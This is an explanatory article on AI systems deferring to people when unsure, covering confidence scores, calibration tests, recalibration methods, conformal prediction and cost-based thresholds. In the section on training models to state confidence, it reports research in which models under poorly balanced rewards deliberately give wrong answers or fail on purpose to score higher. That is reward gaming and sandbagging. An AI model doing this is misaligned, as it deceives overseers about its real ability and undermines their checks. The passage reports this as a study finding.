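# Human-in-the-loop and brain-in-the-loop AI: calling in a person when the machine is unsure

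## What it means for an AI to call in a person when it is unsure

In human-in-the-loop AI, a person decides, checks or corrects some of an AI system's cases while the system runs. In one common version, the system decides most cases alone and hands a case to a person when its confidence falls below a set level. Many websites moderate content this way, with a model removing posts that plainly break the rules and people judging the doubtful ones. In brain-in-the-loop AI, a smaller field, the system uses signals measured from a person's brain in its decisions.

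In these systems, "unsure" means only that the confidence score is low. The system attaches this score to an answer, and it should show how likely the answer is to be right. If the score is inaccurate, the system may call in a person when it doesn't need one, or fail to when it does.

### One case through the loop

Suppose a website uses a model to judge whether comments are abusive. A comment arrives that could be an insult or a joke between friends. The model labels it "abusive" with a confidence score of 78%. The website's operator has set a threshold of 80%, and any case that scores lower goes to a person, so the system puts the comment in a queue. A moderator reads the earlier conversation, which the model never received, and decides that the comment is a joke. The comment stays up, and the system may store the moderator's decision as an example for later training. If the score had been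 90%, the system would have deleted the comment without anyone looking at it.

Deferral means handing a case to a person. Writers on AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as sending messages or running code, call it escalation. The machine's coverage is the share of cases it decides alone.

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of the field, split such a system into a predictor, which produces an answer, and a rejector, which releases the answer or withholds it. Write h(x) for the predictor's answer to case x, c(x) for its confidence and τ for the threshold. The simplest rule is then:

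- if c(x) ≥ τ, output h(x);
- if c(x) < τ, output nothing and defer.

The survey distinguishes two reasons for withholding an answer. A case may be ambiguous, like the comment above: the information the model has does not settle the matter, and more training data of the same kind would not help. Or it may be novel, meaning too unlike the training data, such as a comment in slang that appeared last week. The difference affects how engineers build the rejector. A filter that compares each new case with the training data can catch novelty before the predictor runs, but it cannot identify familiar-looking cases that are hard for the predictor. A rejector that uses the predictor's output can identify them, though it is only as good as the confidence score it uses. Engineers can also train one model to both predict and reject, with "no answer" as one of its possible outputs. This lets the two parts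 adapt to each other but makes the model harder to design.

### Ten thousand cases a day

Suppose a system receives 10,000 cases a day and assigns each case one of four confidence scores. If the scores are accurate, multiplying the number of cases in each group by the group's error rate gives the number of errors. A group of 6,000 cases with a 2% error rate has 120 errors, and the other rows of the table are calculated the same way.

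| Confidence | Cases per day | Machine errors, if the score is true | Cases per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 6,000 | 120 | 50 |
| 90% | 2,000 | 200 | 10 |
| 78% | 1,200 | 264 | about 4.5 |
| 60% | 800 | 320 | 2.5 |
| All | 10,000 | 904 | about 11 |

Without human review, this machine is right on about 91% of cases. A threshold of 80% sends the two lower groups, 2,000 cases a day, to people and leaves coverage at 80%. Those cases include 584 of the 904 errors. The machine was already right on the other 1,416 cases, so reviewers spend most of their time on cases that didn't need them. The remaining 320 errors have scores of 90% or more, and the system acts on them without review.

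All of this assumes calibration, which means that stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. For example, nine in ten answers given with 90% confidence should be right. It also doesn't yet account for reviewers' own mistakes, so they may not correct all of the 584 errors.

### Three ways to share a decision

Deferral is one way for a person and a model to work on the same task. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three basic arrangements.

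With AI assistance, the model advises and the person decides every case. For example, a radiologist might consult a computer's reading of a scan before writing the report. This may reduce the effort each case takes, but not the number of cases the person has to handle.

In combination, the person and the model both judge the case, and a formula merges their judgements. Astronomers have identified supernovae by merging the classifications of volunteers with those of a neural network. One such formula, from Kerrigan and colleagues, uses Bayes' rule and the person's track record. Suppose the model gives a comment a 60% chance of being abusive, and a moderator who is right 90% of the time on both abusive and harmless comments also judges it abusive. The combined probability is (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), or about 93%. If the moderator judges it harmless, the probability of abuse drops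 to about 14%. The calculation assumes that, among comments with the same true label, the moderator's mistakes are independent of the model's. This is a strong assumption because the same comment may well mislead both, and Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the assumption fails as the model approaches the best possible classifier.

With delegation, each case goes to either the person or the model, and whoever receives it decides alone. Content moderation as described above is an example. Delegation is the only one of the three that reduces the number of cases people must look at, which is why companies with large volumes want it. It is also the only one in which nobody checks the model's decision when it is confident but wrong.

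The usual hope for all three is complementarity, where the person and the machine together do better than either would alone. People can contribute because they often know things the model does not. For example, a family doctor who has seen a patient for years knows things that are not in the record the model uses.

Researchers classify these arrangements differently. *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2026) also lists three, but not the same three. In "human overseeing", a person accepts or rejects each machine prediction, as when a dermatologist confirms or overrules a computer's finding of melanoma, a skin cancer. "Learning to abstain" is delegation. In "learning together", the person and machine correct each other over repeated rounds. Combination by formula has no separate category. The paper also defines human-in-the-loop more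 strictly than most engineers would, as a system whose human experts keep responsibility for the final decision, which a moderator who sees only one comment in five hardly has for the other four.

### From rejected characters to escalating agents

The idea dates back to at least 1957, when C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation considered machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on checks. Worn ink and noisy sensors made some characters ambiguous. Chow assigned a penalty to each outcome, lowest for a correct reading, higher for a rejection and highest for a misreading, and derived the rule with the lowest expected penalty. In a second paper, in 1970, Chow stated the rule in the form that later work adopted: reject a character whenever the probability of its most likely identity falls below 1 − t, where t is a number the designer sets. Rejected characters went to a rescan or to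 "manual inspection" by a person. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

Two of Chow's results from 1970 apply to the table of 10,000 cases. The first is that rejecting cases usually removes fewer errors than the number of cases rejected, because some of the rejected answers would have been right. Removing each error also takes more rejections as the error rate falls. Reviewers of the 60% group find an error in every two or three cases, while reviewers of the 98% group would open fifty to find one. The second result is that a designer can compute the error rate from the probabilities alone, without checking any answers, provided the probabilities are the true ones. The figure of 904 was computed this way and depends on the same condition.

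Later work on selective classification, which Geifman and El-Yaniv extended to deep neural networks in 2017, treats the choice as a trade-off between coverage (the share of cases the model keeps) and accuracy on those cases. It leaves out what happens to the rest. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel objected to this omission in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), because whoever decides the rejected cases is better at some than at others. Their example is a model that screens for melanoma and does badly on a type without pigment. A rule based on the model's confidence sends all such cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at that type, the patient would have been better off with the model's uncertain answer.

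Their remedy, learning to defer, changes what the system minimizes in training. Let s be 1 when the system defers a case and 0 when it does not. The two approaches then add up these losses over all cases:

- rejection: (1 − s) × machine's loss + s × a fixed penalty;
- learning to defer: (1 − s) × machine's loss + s × person's loss on that case.

Chow's setting is the special case of the newer one in which the person's loss is the same on every case. When the only aim is to be right as often as possible, the best rule, as Nalisnick and colleagues set it out, is to defer when the person is more likely than the model to be right on that case. Under this rule, the machine keeps a case from the 60% group if reviewers get such cases right only 55% of the time, but hands over a case from the 90% group to a person who gets them right 97% of the time.

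Madras and colleagues tested the method with simulated decision-makers: one accurate, one heavily biased against a group, and one unreliable on some groups of cases. Deferring models improved the accuracy or the fairness of the whole system. This is good evidence that the training method works when it has data on the person's errors, but weaker evidence about doctors or judges, whose errors may be harder to predict. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) traces this line of research back to Chow and extends it to systems that choose which expert should take a case and what extra information to acquire for that expert.

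The question is more complicated for agents built on large language models, because an agent takes many steps and could stop to ask at any of them. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that whenever an agent acts, it implicitly decides not to ask. They had eight language models make predictions about hotel bookings, loan applications, abusive comments and film preferences. Each model was also told how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases, and then chose between implementing its answer and escalating to a person. All eight escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but the accuracy at which they escalated half the time varied widely. For GPT-5-mini, this threshold was about 53%. The fitted line for Llama 3.3 70B implies that it would still escalate more than half the time at 100%. Nobody had set these thresholds, so a company that swaps one model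 for another may change how much work reaches its staff without meaning to.

Builders of agents also add triggers that don't depend on confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that an agent escalates if its probability of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Under this rule, an agent that is 99% sure it should permanently delete a customer's files still has to ask a person. The person's correction enters the agent's working context, where it can change the rest of the plan immediately, before any retraining.

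Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is consistent with the agent having some sense of its own uncertainty, although Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. The same study found that 73% of the tool calls made through the company's public interface appeared to have some form of human involvement. That figure includes routine approval of each step, so it doesn't measure how often a person was brought in because the agent was unsure. Routine approval has since become less common as the default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), a classifier on several subscription plans now screens each action and blocks those that look irreversible,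 destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The classifier responds to risk rather than to the agent's uncertainty, and an agent can be quite confident about a risky step.

### Four jobs for a brain signal

The phrase "brain-in-the-loop" has no settled definition. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Brain–Computer Interface*, apply it to brain-computer interfaces in general, meaning any direct link between a brain and a device, including those in which a computer stimulates the brain with magnetic pulses, electric current or ultrasound. By that definition, a stimulator for rehabilitation counts even if no AI system relies on anyone's judgement. A narrower definition, in which signals measured from a person's brain inform the system's decisions, is more useful for comparison with human-in-the-loop systems. Most of this work uses EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity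 through electrodes on the scalp. Systems can use the signal in four rather different ways.

When the person acts as a reviewer, the machine defers a case as usual, but the person answers with a brain response instead of a keystroke. In *Uncertainty Aware Human-machine Collaboration in Camouflaged Object Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a vision model searches images for hidden objects and estimates its own confidence. It sends images with low confidence scores to a person, who views them in a rapid stream while an EEG system picks up the brain response.

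With an **alarm**, the machine has already acted without asking for help. When a person watching notices a mistake, their brain produces a brief response called an error-related potential, which the system uses as a signal to stop or correct itself. In principle, an alarm can catch the confident errors that a threshold lets through, provided that someone is watching.

**Weight on a vote.** Several people judge the same case, and a collaborative brain-computer interface estimates each person's confidence from their brain signals. Votes from people who seem more confident count for more. This is a form of combination in which the confidence score describes the people rather than the machine.

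The brain signal can serve as a command that tells the machine what to do. In one example that Gao and colleagues describe, a person imagines a movement, a decoder turns the resulting brain activity into an instruction, and a prosthetic hand carries it out. *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* (2025) proposes using decoded brain signals in the same way to direct AI agents that run on language models. The machine may be able to do the task but unsure what the person wants. If it asks, the reply may have to come through the same noisy brain signal, which drifts as the person tires or loses attention.

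## Getting a confidence score and testing it

A system that defers to a person when its confidence is low needs a confidence score to compare with its threshold. Engineers can get that score in several ways, which differ in how much computation and access to the model they require.

### Where the score comes from

The cheapest score is one that a classifier computes anyway. For each possible label k, a neural network produces a raw number z_k, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

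p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The highest of these probabilities is the confidence score. Language models compute similar probabilities for each token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying them gives the probability of a whole answer. This product is tiny for long answers, so researchers often take its T-th root, where T is the number of tokens. The result still mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. For example, a model may give almost all its probability to Paris as the capital of France, but split it between the answers "Paris" and "It's Paris".

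An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting points. Suppose ten models judge two comments. For one comment, all ten put the chance of abuse at 50%. For the other, five put it at 95% and five at 5%. The average is 50% both times, but the first comment is probably ambiguous, while the second is probably one the models have not learned enough to judge. The system in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to decide where a case goes. It sends a case to a stronger judge only when the judge's extra knowledge is likely to help, and abstains when the case itself is ambiguous. The method needs several independent human labels per case, and it gains little when the ambiguous cases are mostly the ones the model has not learned. An ensemble of ten models also costs about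 ten times as much to train and run as a single model.

A single language model can replace an ensemble, because it picks its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently on different runs. Self-consistency means running the model K times, taking the most common answer and using its share of the runs as the score. If seven of ten runs agree, the score is 70%. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals, but each run takes as much computation as the first. The total is especially large for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

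Counting votes is easy when the answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters. With free text, two different sentences may mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the question (ten in their main experiments).
2. Group answers that imply each other, with a language model judging whether they do.
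3. Compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ P(c) ln P(c), where P(c) is the probability of group c or simply its share of the answers.

In one of their examples, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. If six of ten answers name one variant and four name the other, the entropy is about 0.67. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero, even if their wording differs. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes how to convert entropy into a score that falls from 1 toward 0 as entropy rises. The score keeps cases ranked by uncertainty, but it isn't necessarily the probability that an answer is right. The method also misses consistent errors, because a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in all ten answers, which gives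 an entropy of zero.

A model can also state its confidence as a number or in words such as "fairly sure". This adds only a few tokens and works through any chat interface, but the numbers tend to cluster. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to mathematics problems from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 50%, and even the scores for wrong answers clustered at high values.

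The last source is the model's internal activity. To build a probe, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, record its activations (the numbers its layers compute) and train a small classifier to predict from them whether the answer is right. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) did this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* with models that forecast news events. Their simplest probe averages one layer's activations over all the tokens and takes a weighted sum of that average. The forecasting model stays unchanged and writes no extra tokens. However, researchers need access to the activations and a large set of answers marked right or wrong. For two of the models, they used 11,835 answers to 3,945 questions.

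Probes can also reduce the computation needed for other scores. According to *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), semantic entropy takes five to ten runs per question, while a probe can approximate it from one.

### Testing whether the numbers are true

All the usual tests require the confidence score for each case and a record of whether the answer was right. Suppose someone checks every answer in the 10,000 cases from the earlier table and finds the model overconfident.

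| Reported confidence | Cases | Share actually right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 6,000 | 88% | 10 points |
| 90% | 2,000 | 75% | 15 points |
| 78% | 1,200 | 65% | 13 points |
| 60% | 800 | 55% | 5 points |

A reliability diagram plots the share of right answers against the reported confidence. The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and points below it, like all four here, indicate overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For groups m with n_m of the N cases each, it is the average gap, weighted by group size:

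ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |share right in m − average confidence in m|

Here that is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.12 × 0.13 + 0.08 × 0.05, or about 0.11. With a threshold of 80%, the machine decides the top two groups alone and makes 1,220 errors there, nearly four times the 320 expected from its scores.

Real scores take many values, so testers first sort them into bins, often ten of equal width. The result depends on the bins, because too-high and too-low scores in the same bin cancel out. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) raise this problem in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, but their main complaint is that developers rarely publish calibration results. They checked the reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures.

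The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence q and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (q − y)²

A lower score is better. If an answer has a true chance p of being right and the reported confidence is q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Only the last term depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule because reporting the true probability gives the best expected score.

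### Why calibration is not enough

In the original table, the scores were accurate and the machine was right on 9,096 of the 10,000 cases. Another model could give the same answers but report 90.96% confidence in every one. It would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but useless for deferral, because no threshold could separate the doubtful cases from the rest. With a threshold of 80%, reviewers would get none of the cases, and with a threshold of 95%, they would get all of them.

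This model lacks discrimination. The most common measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The curve plots the share of right answers above each possible threshold against the share of wrong answers above it.

A risk-coverage curve more closely reflects what a deferring system does. It plots the error rate among the cases the machine keeps against coverage, the share of all cases it keeps. With the four accurate scores, the error rate is 2% at 60% coverage, 4% at 80%, 6.3% at 92% and 9% when the machine keeps everything. With the constant score, the machine can only choose which cases to keep at random, so the expected error rate is 9% at every level of coverage.

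| Test | Four accurate scores | 90.96% for every case |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.070 | 0.082 |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Error rate at 80% coverage | 4% | 9% |

The Brier score does separate the two models, because it reflects both properties. It equals calibration error, minus resolution (how far the groups' accuracies spread around the average), plus the uncertainty from the overall error rate. For the four accurate scores, this is 0 − 0.013 + 0.082 = 0.069. For the constant score, the resolution is zero, so nothing is subtracted.

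AUROC alone is not enough either. Subtracting 30 points from every confidence score leaves AUROC unchanged, even though the scores would then be badly wrong. AUROC also averages over all thresholds, while a working system uses one, so two models with the same AUROC can leave different numbers of errors at the coverage a company wants.

### How the sources compare

No source of confidence scores is best in every setting. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method, semantic entropy, on 30 combinations of models and question sets, and it reached an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy computed from the exact wording reached 0.691, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity reached 0.687. The models dated from 2023 or earlier, before long written reasoning became common.

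Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, ran three newer models on 17 tasks. They compared stated confidence with agreement among repeated answers, and also tried a plain average of the two. These are the AUROCs:

| Subject | Stated, 1 run | Stated, 8 runs | Agreement, 8 runs | Both, 2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
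| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Two runs with both signals beat eight runs with either signal alone, which suggests that the signals catch partly different errors. In these results, combining them looks like the most efficient option for anyone who can only reach a model through its chat interface.

Stated confidence can be much worse in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 4B gave its highest confidence on 97.7% of test questions and got 57.2% right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely above chance. The entropy of its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.701, and probes scored between 0.619 and 0.837, depending on the layer and token they read. So the model's activity contained information about its errors that its stated confidence left out.

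In Sarfati and colleagues' main forecasting model, the stated confidence ranked the answers as well as a probe did, with an AUROC of about 0.76 for both. But the stated confidence could be too high. Forecasts stated at 93% came true 70% of the time, and the probe cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.093 to 0.044. In a larger model, the stated confidence was nearly the same whether the model forecast immediately or after written reasoning, and forecasting immediately was 50 to 70 times cheaper. At least for this forecaster, a system could decide whether to call in a person before generating the reasoning.

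Token probabilities tend to be too high in reasoning models, which have usually settled on an answer in their working before they write it out. Each token of the written answer then looks almost certain. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.72 for these probabilities but an ECE of 0.36. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also reports scores that separate right from wrong answers well but have a high ECE.

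### Repairing the numbers

If a score ranks cases well but is too high, an engineer can often correct it. The engineer sets aside cases that the model did not train on, has people check the model's answers, and fits a formula that maps reported scores to observed accuracy. Using training cases would overstate the model's accuracy on new cases, since models tend to be more accurate and more confident on examples they have seen.

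Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T before applying softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A T above 1 makes the model less confident. The engineer tries different values on the held-out cases and keeps the one that gives the true labels the highest probability overall, usually by minimizing the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the true label. With two labels, T = 2 replaces the odds with their square root. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. Likewise, 98% becomes 87.5%, 78% becomes about 65% and 60% becomes about 55%. These are almost exactly the accuracies in the overconfident example. Chuan Guo and colleagues popularized the method in 2017, when they found it worked well on the overconfident image and text classifiers of the time.

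Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, to turn any raw score s into a probability:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

Because b can shift all the scores up or down, this method can correct some errors that temperature scaling can't. It also works on scores that aren't probabilities, such as entropy.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. The engineer sorts the held-out cases by score and writes 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. If a block of cases has a higher average than the next block up, the procedure merges them and gives every case in the merged block their joint average. It repeats this until the averages never fall as the scores rise. If six cases, from lowest score to highest, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, the second and third are out of order, so each becomes 0.5. The new scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1,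 1, 1. This method can fit almost any pattern of overconfidence, but with little data it can give unjustified scores. Here it gives the top three cases a confidence of 100%, which six cases are far too few to support.

If a repair rescales the scores with a strictly increasing function, the cases stay in the same order, so the AUROC and the risk-coverage curve don't change. In the overconfident example, AUROC is 0.67 before and after. The repair moves the 90% group down to 75%, below the 80% threshold, so 2,000 more cases go to people, but the engineer could have done the same by raising the threshold on the old scores to 95%. The benefit of the repair is that a score of 80% now means roughly an 80% chance of being right, so the engineer can choose a threshold by reasoning about costs.

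Temperature scaling is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of cases by top score only when there are two labels, though researchers often describe it as leaving the ranking unchanged. Suppose a model gives one case probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, and another case 55%, 45% and practically zero. The first has the higher top score. With T = 2, the top scores become about 46% and 53%, and the order reverses. Isotonic regression can also lose information, because it can give the same score to cases whose original scores differed.

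Recalibrating a confidence score can't make up for a weak source. Sarfati and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on competition mathematics that differed from the probes' training problems. Token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.752 and, even after isotonic regression, an ECE of 0.270, while a probe had an AUROC of 0.894 and an ECE of 0.083. In a version of the model trained to state its confidence, the probe still ranked answers better, but its ECE of 0.143 was slightly higher than the 0.125 for stated confidence after isotonic regression.

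### A set of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, takes another approach. Instead of one answer with a score, it produces a set of answers that contains the true one at a rate the engineer chooses. For a rate of 90%, one version works like this:

1. Take 999 checked cases. For each one, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label.
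2. Sort these values from smallest to largest and call the 900th one v. With n cases and an allowed miss rate of α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new case, output every label with a probability of at least 1 − v.

If the new case comes from the same source as the other 999, its value is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 positions in the sorted list. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the set contains the true label. The 90% chance holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor model usually produces larger and less useful sets.

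This suits deferral, because a set with more than one label is a natural reason to call in a person. If v is 0.85, any label with a probability of at least 15% enters the set. A comment that the model rates 78% abusive and 22% harmless gets both labels and goes to a moderator. A comment rated 92% abusive gets only the abusive label, so the machine acts on its own.

However, the 90% guarantee applies to the average over all cases, not to the cases the machine decides alone. Suppose 40% of comments get both labels. Those sets always contain the right label, so all the misses, up to 10% of all cases, fall among the other 60%. The machine could therefore be wrong on one in six of its own decisions while the guarantee holds. The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which means that the new case and the calibration cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. A wave of new slang would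 break that assumption, and it can just as easily make a fitted temperature unreliable.

### Training models to state their confidence

The repairs above don't change the model itself, but since 2025 several groups have trained language models to state their confidence more accurately. Ordinary training on questions with checkable answers doesn't reward this accuracy. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.

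Damani and colleagues have the model give an answer and a confidence q. They reward right answers and subtract the squared error of the confidence, so a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

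The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. With the squared error alone, a model can get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that a small model's accuracy fell to almost zero under that reward. They also tried doubling the weight of the squared error. The expected reward for an honest attempt is then 2p² − p, which is negative below p = 0.5, so the model scores higher by failing on purpose at questions it would probably get wrong. On one set of questions, accuracy fell from 21% to under 10% on the hard ones and from 63% to 53% on the easy ones. With the original weight, accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training in most of their tests.

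The balanced reward works well on questions like those in training. Damani and colleagues used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the paragraphs. Compared with ordinary training, their method reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, while accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%. On six unfamiliar question sets, it reduced ECE from 0.46 to 0.21, so the stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average.

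Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used an algebraically equivalent reward and got a similar result. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly. Training also cut the share of the model's wrong answers given with confidence above 70% from 88.6% to 3.9%. This share may be the most useful figure for a deferring system, because confident errors never reach a reviewer.

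A lower ECE doesn't always mean the model has learned to distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the same reward and found that ECE fell while AUROC stayed flat. They attribute this to the way the model's stated confidence scores bunch together. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using its own outputs, so a model that almost never outputs a confidence of 30% gets almost no feedback on that score.

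Their remedy is an extra stage of training on examples before the reinforcement learning starts. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target halfway between the question's success rate and its own result. If 20 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%. They then use equal numbers of examples for every target value. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* shows why this balance matters. In that study, nearly all the training examples had high targets, and the model's best strategy was to give 95% confidence for every question. Wang and colleagues' extra stage reduced ECE on mathematics from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863. On other kinds of questions the AUROC gain was smaller, from 0.694 to 0.713.

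*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) shows the same problem in an agent that does household tasks in a text simulation. The agent succeeded on only 5.7% of steps, and training lowered its average confidence from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. Much of the improvement in ECE and the Brier score came from the agent learning that it usually fails, which doesn't tell anyone which steps to check.

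Prompting can also improve stated confidence without changing the model. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have a model play a 50-question game that scores its confidence, then put the record of the game before each new question and ask the model to think step by step. Across four models, average ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.130. Most of the improvement came from the step-by-step instruction, which alone lowered ECE to 0.166. On o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that was already fairly well calibrated, ECE improved from 0.101 to 0.087, but AUROC fell from 0.720 to 0.684. A company using o3-mini's stated confidence to choose cases for review would probably do better without the game.

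## Setting the threshold and choosing who decides

The 80% threshold in the earlier examples was arbitrary. If the confidence scores are calibrated, an engineer can calculate a better one from the cost of a review and the cost of an error.

### What a review and an error cost

Let r be the cost of one review by a person and e the cost of acting on one wrong answer. Suppose for now that the reviewer is always right. If the machine's answer has probability p of being right, acting on it costs (1 − p) × e on average, while deferring costs r. Deferring is cheaper when (1 − p) × e > r, which rearranges to:

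p < 1 − r/e

So the best threshold is 1 − r/e. This is Chow's rule from 1970, with r/e as the number t that the designer sets. Because only the ratio matters, a company just has to judge how many reviews it would pay for to avoid one error, without putting a price on either. The threshold is 50% if the answer is 2, 87.5% if it is 8, and 99% if it is 100.

This example uses r = 1 and e = 8 with the original table of 10,000 cases, where the scores were accurate. With no deferral, the machine's 904 errors cost 7,232. A threshold of 87.5% defers the 2,000 cases in the 78% and 60% groups. Reviewing them costs 2,000 and the remaining 320 errors cost 2,560, for a total of 4,560. Deferring the 90% group as well would add 2,000 in review costs but save only 1,600 by preventing 200 errors.

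The calculation depends on calibration. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the scores has the same effect as moving the threshold. If every score is 10 points too high, a threshold of 87.5% works like one of 77.5%, and costs rise as the bias grows in either direction. The overconfident machine from the calibration table was right only 75% of the time when it reported 90% confidence, so those answers should have gone to the reviewers. A threshold of 87.5% leaves them with the machine, at a total cost of 11,760 a day. Sending them to the reviewers would cut that to 9,760.

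### When the reviewer can be wrong

Now let a be the reviewer's chance of being right. Deferring costs r for the review plus (1 − a) × e for the reviewer's possible error, so it is cheaper than acting when:

a − p > r/e

The person's chance of being right must exceed the machine's by more than r/e, which is 12.5 percentage points when r = 1 and e = 8.

Suppose the reviewers are right 80% of the time on every kind of case.

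| Policy | Reviews | Reviewers' errors | Machine's errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deferral | 0 | 0 | 904 | 7,232 |
| Defer 2,000, perfect reviewers | 2,000 | 0 | 320 | 4,560 |
| Defer 2,000, reviewers 80% right | 2,000 | 400 | 320 | 7,760 |
| Defer 800, reviewers 80% right | 800 | 160 | 584 | 6,752 |

With these reviewers, deferring 2,000 cases is worse than having no review because of the 78% group. The reviewers are only 2 points better than the machine there, so the company pays for 1,200 reviews to prevent 24 errors. In the 60% group they are 20 points better, so deferring only those 800 cases saves money.

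A company that tracked only accuracy could miss the rise in total cost, because deferring 2,000 cases to these reviewers reduces errors from 904 to 720. The machine is right on 70.8% of those cases, so any reviewer above 70.8% improves accuracy. To lower the total cost, a reviewer has to be right more than 83.3% of the time. The company also has to measure reviewer accuracy, a, on deferred cases, since reviewers tend to do worse on these than on ordinary ones.

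### When one kind of error costs more

So far every error has carried the same penalty. On a website, leaving an abusive comment up may do more harm than deleting a harmless one. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a review, 4 for deleting a harmless comment and 16 for leaving an abusive one up, and the reviewers are perfect. The system should delete a comment by itself when the chance that it is harmless is below 1/4, which means the probability of abuse is above 75%. It should leave a comment up by itself when the probability of abuse is below 1/16, or about 6%. It should send everything in between to a person.

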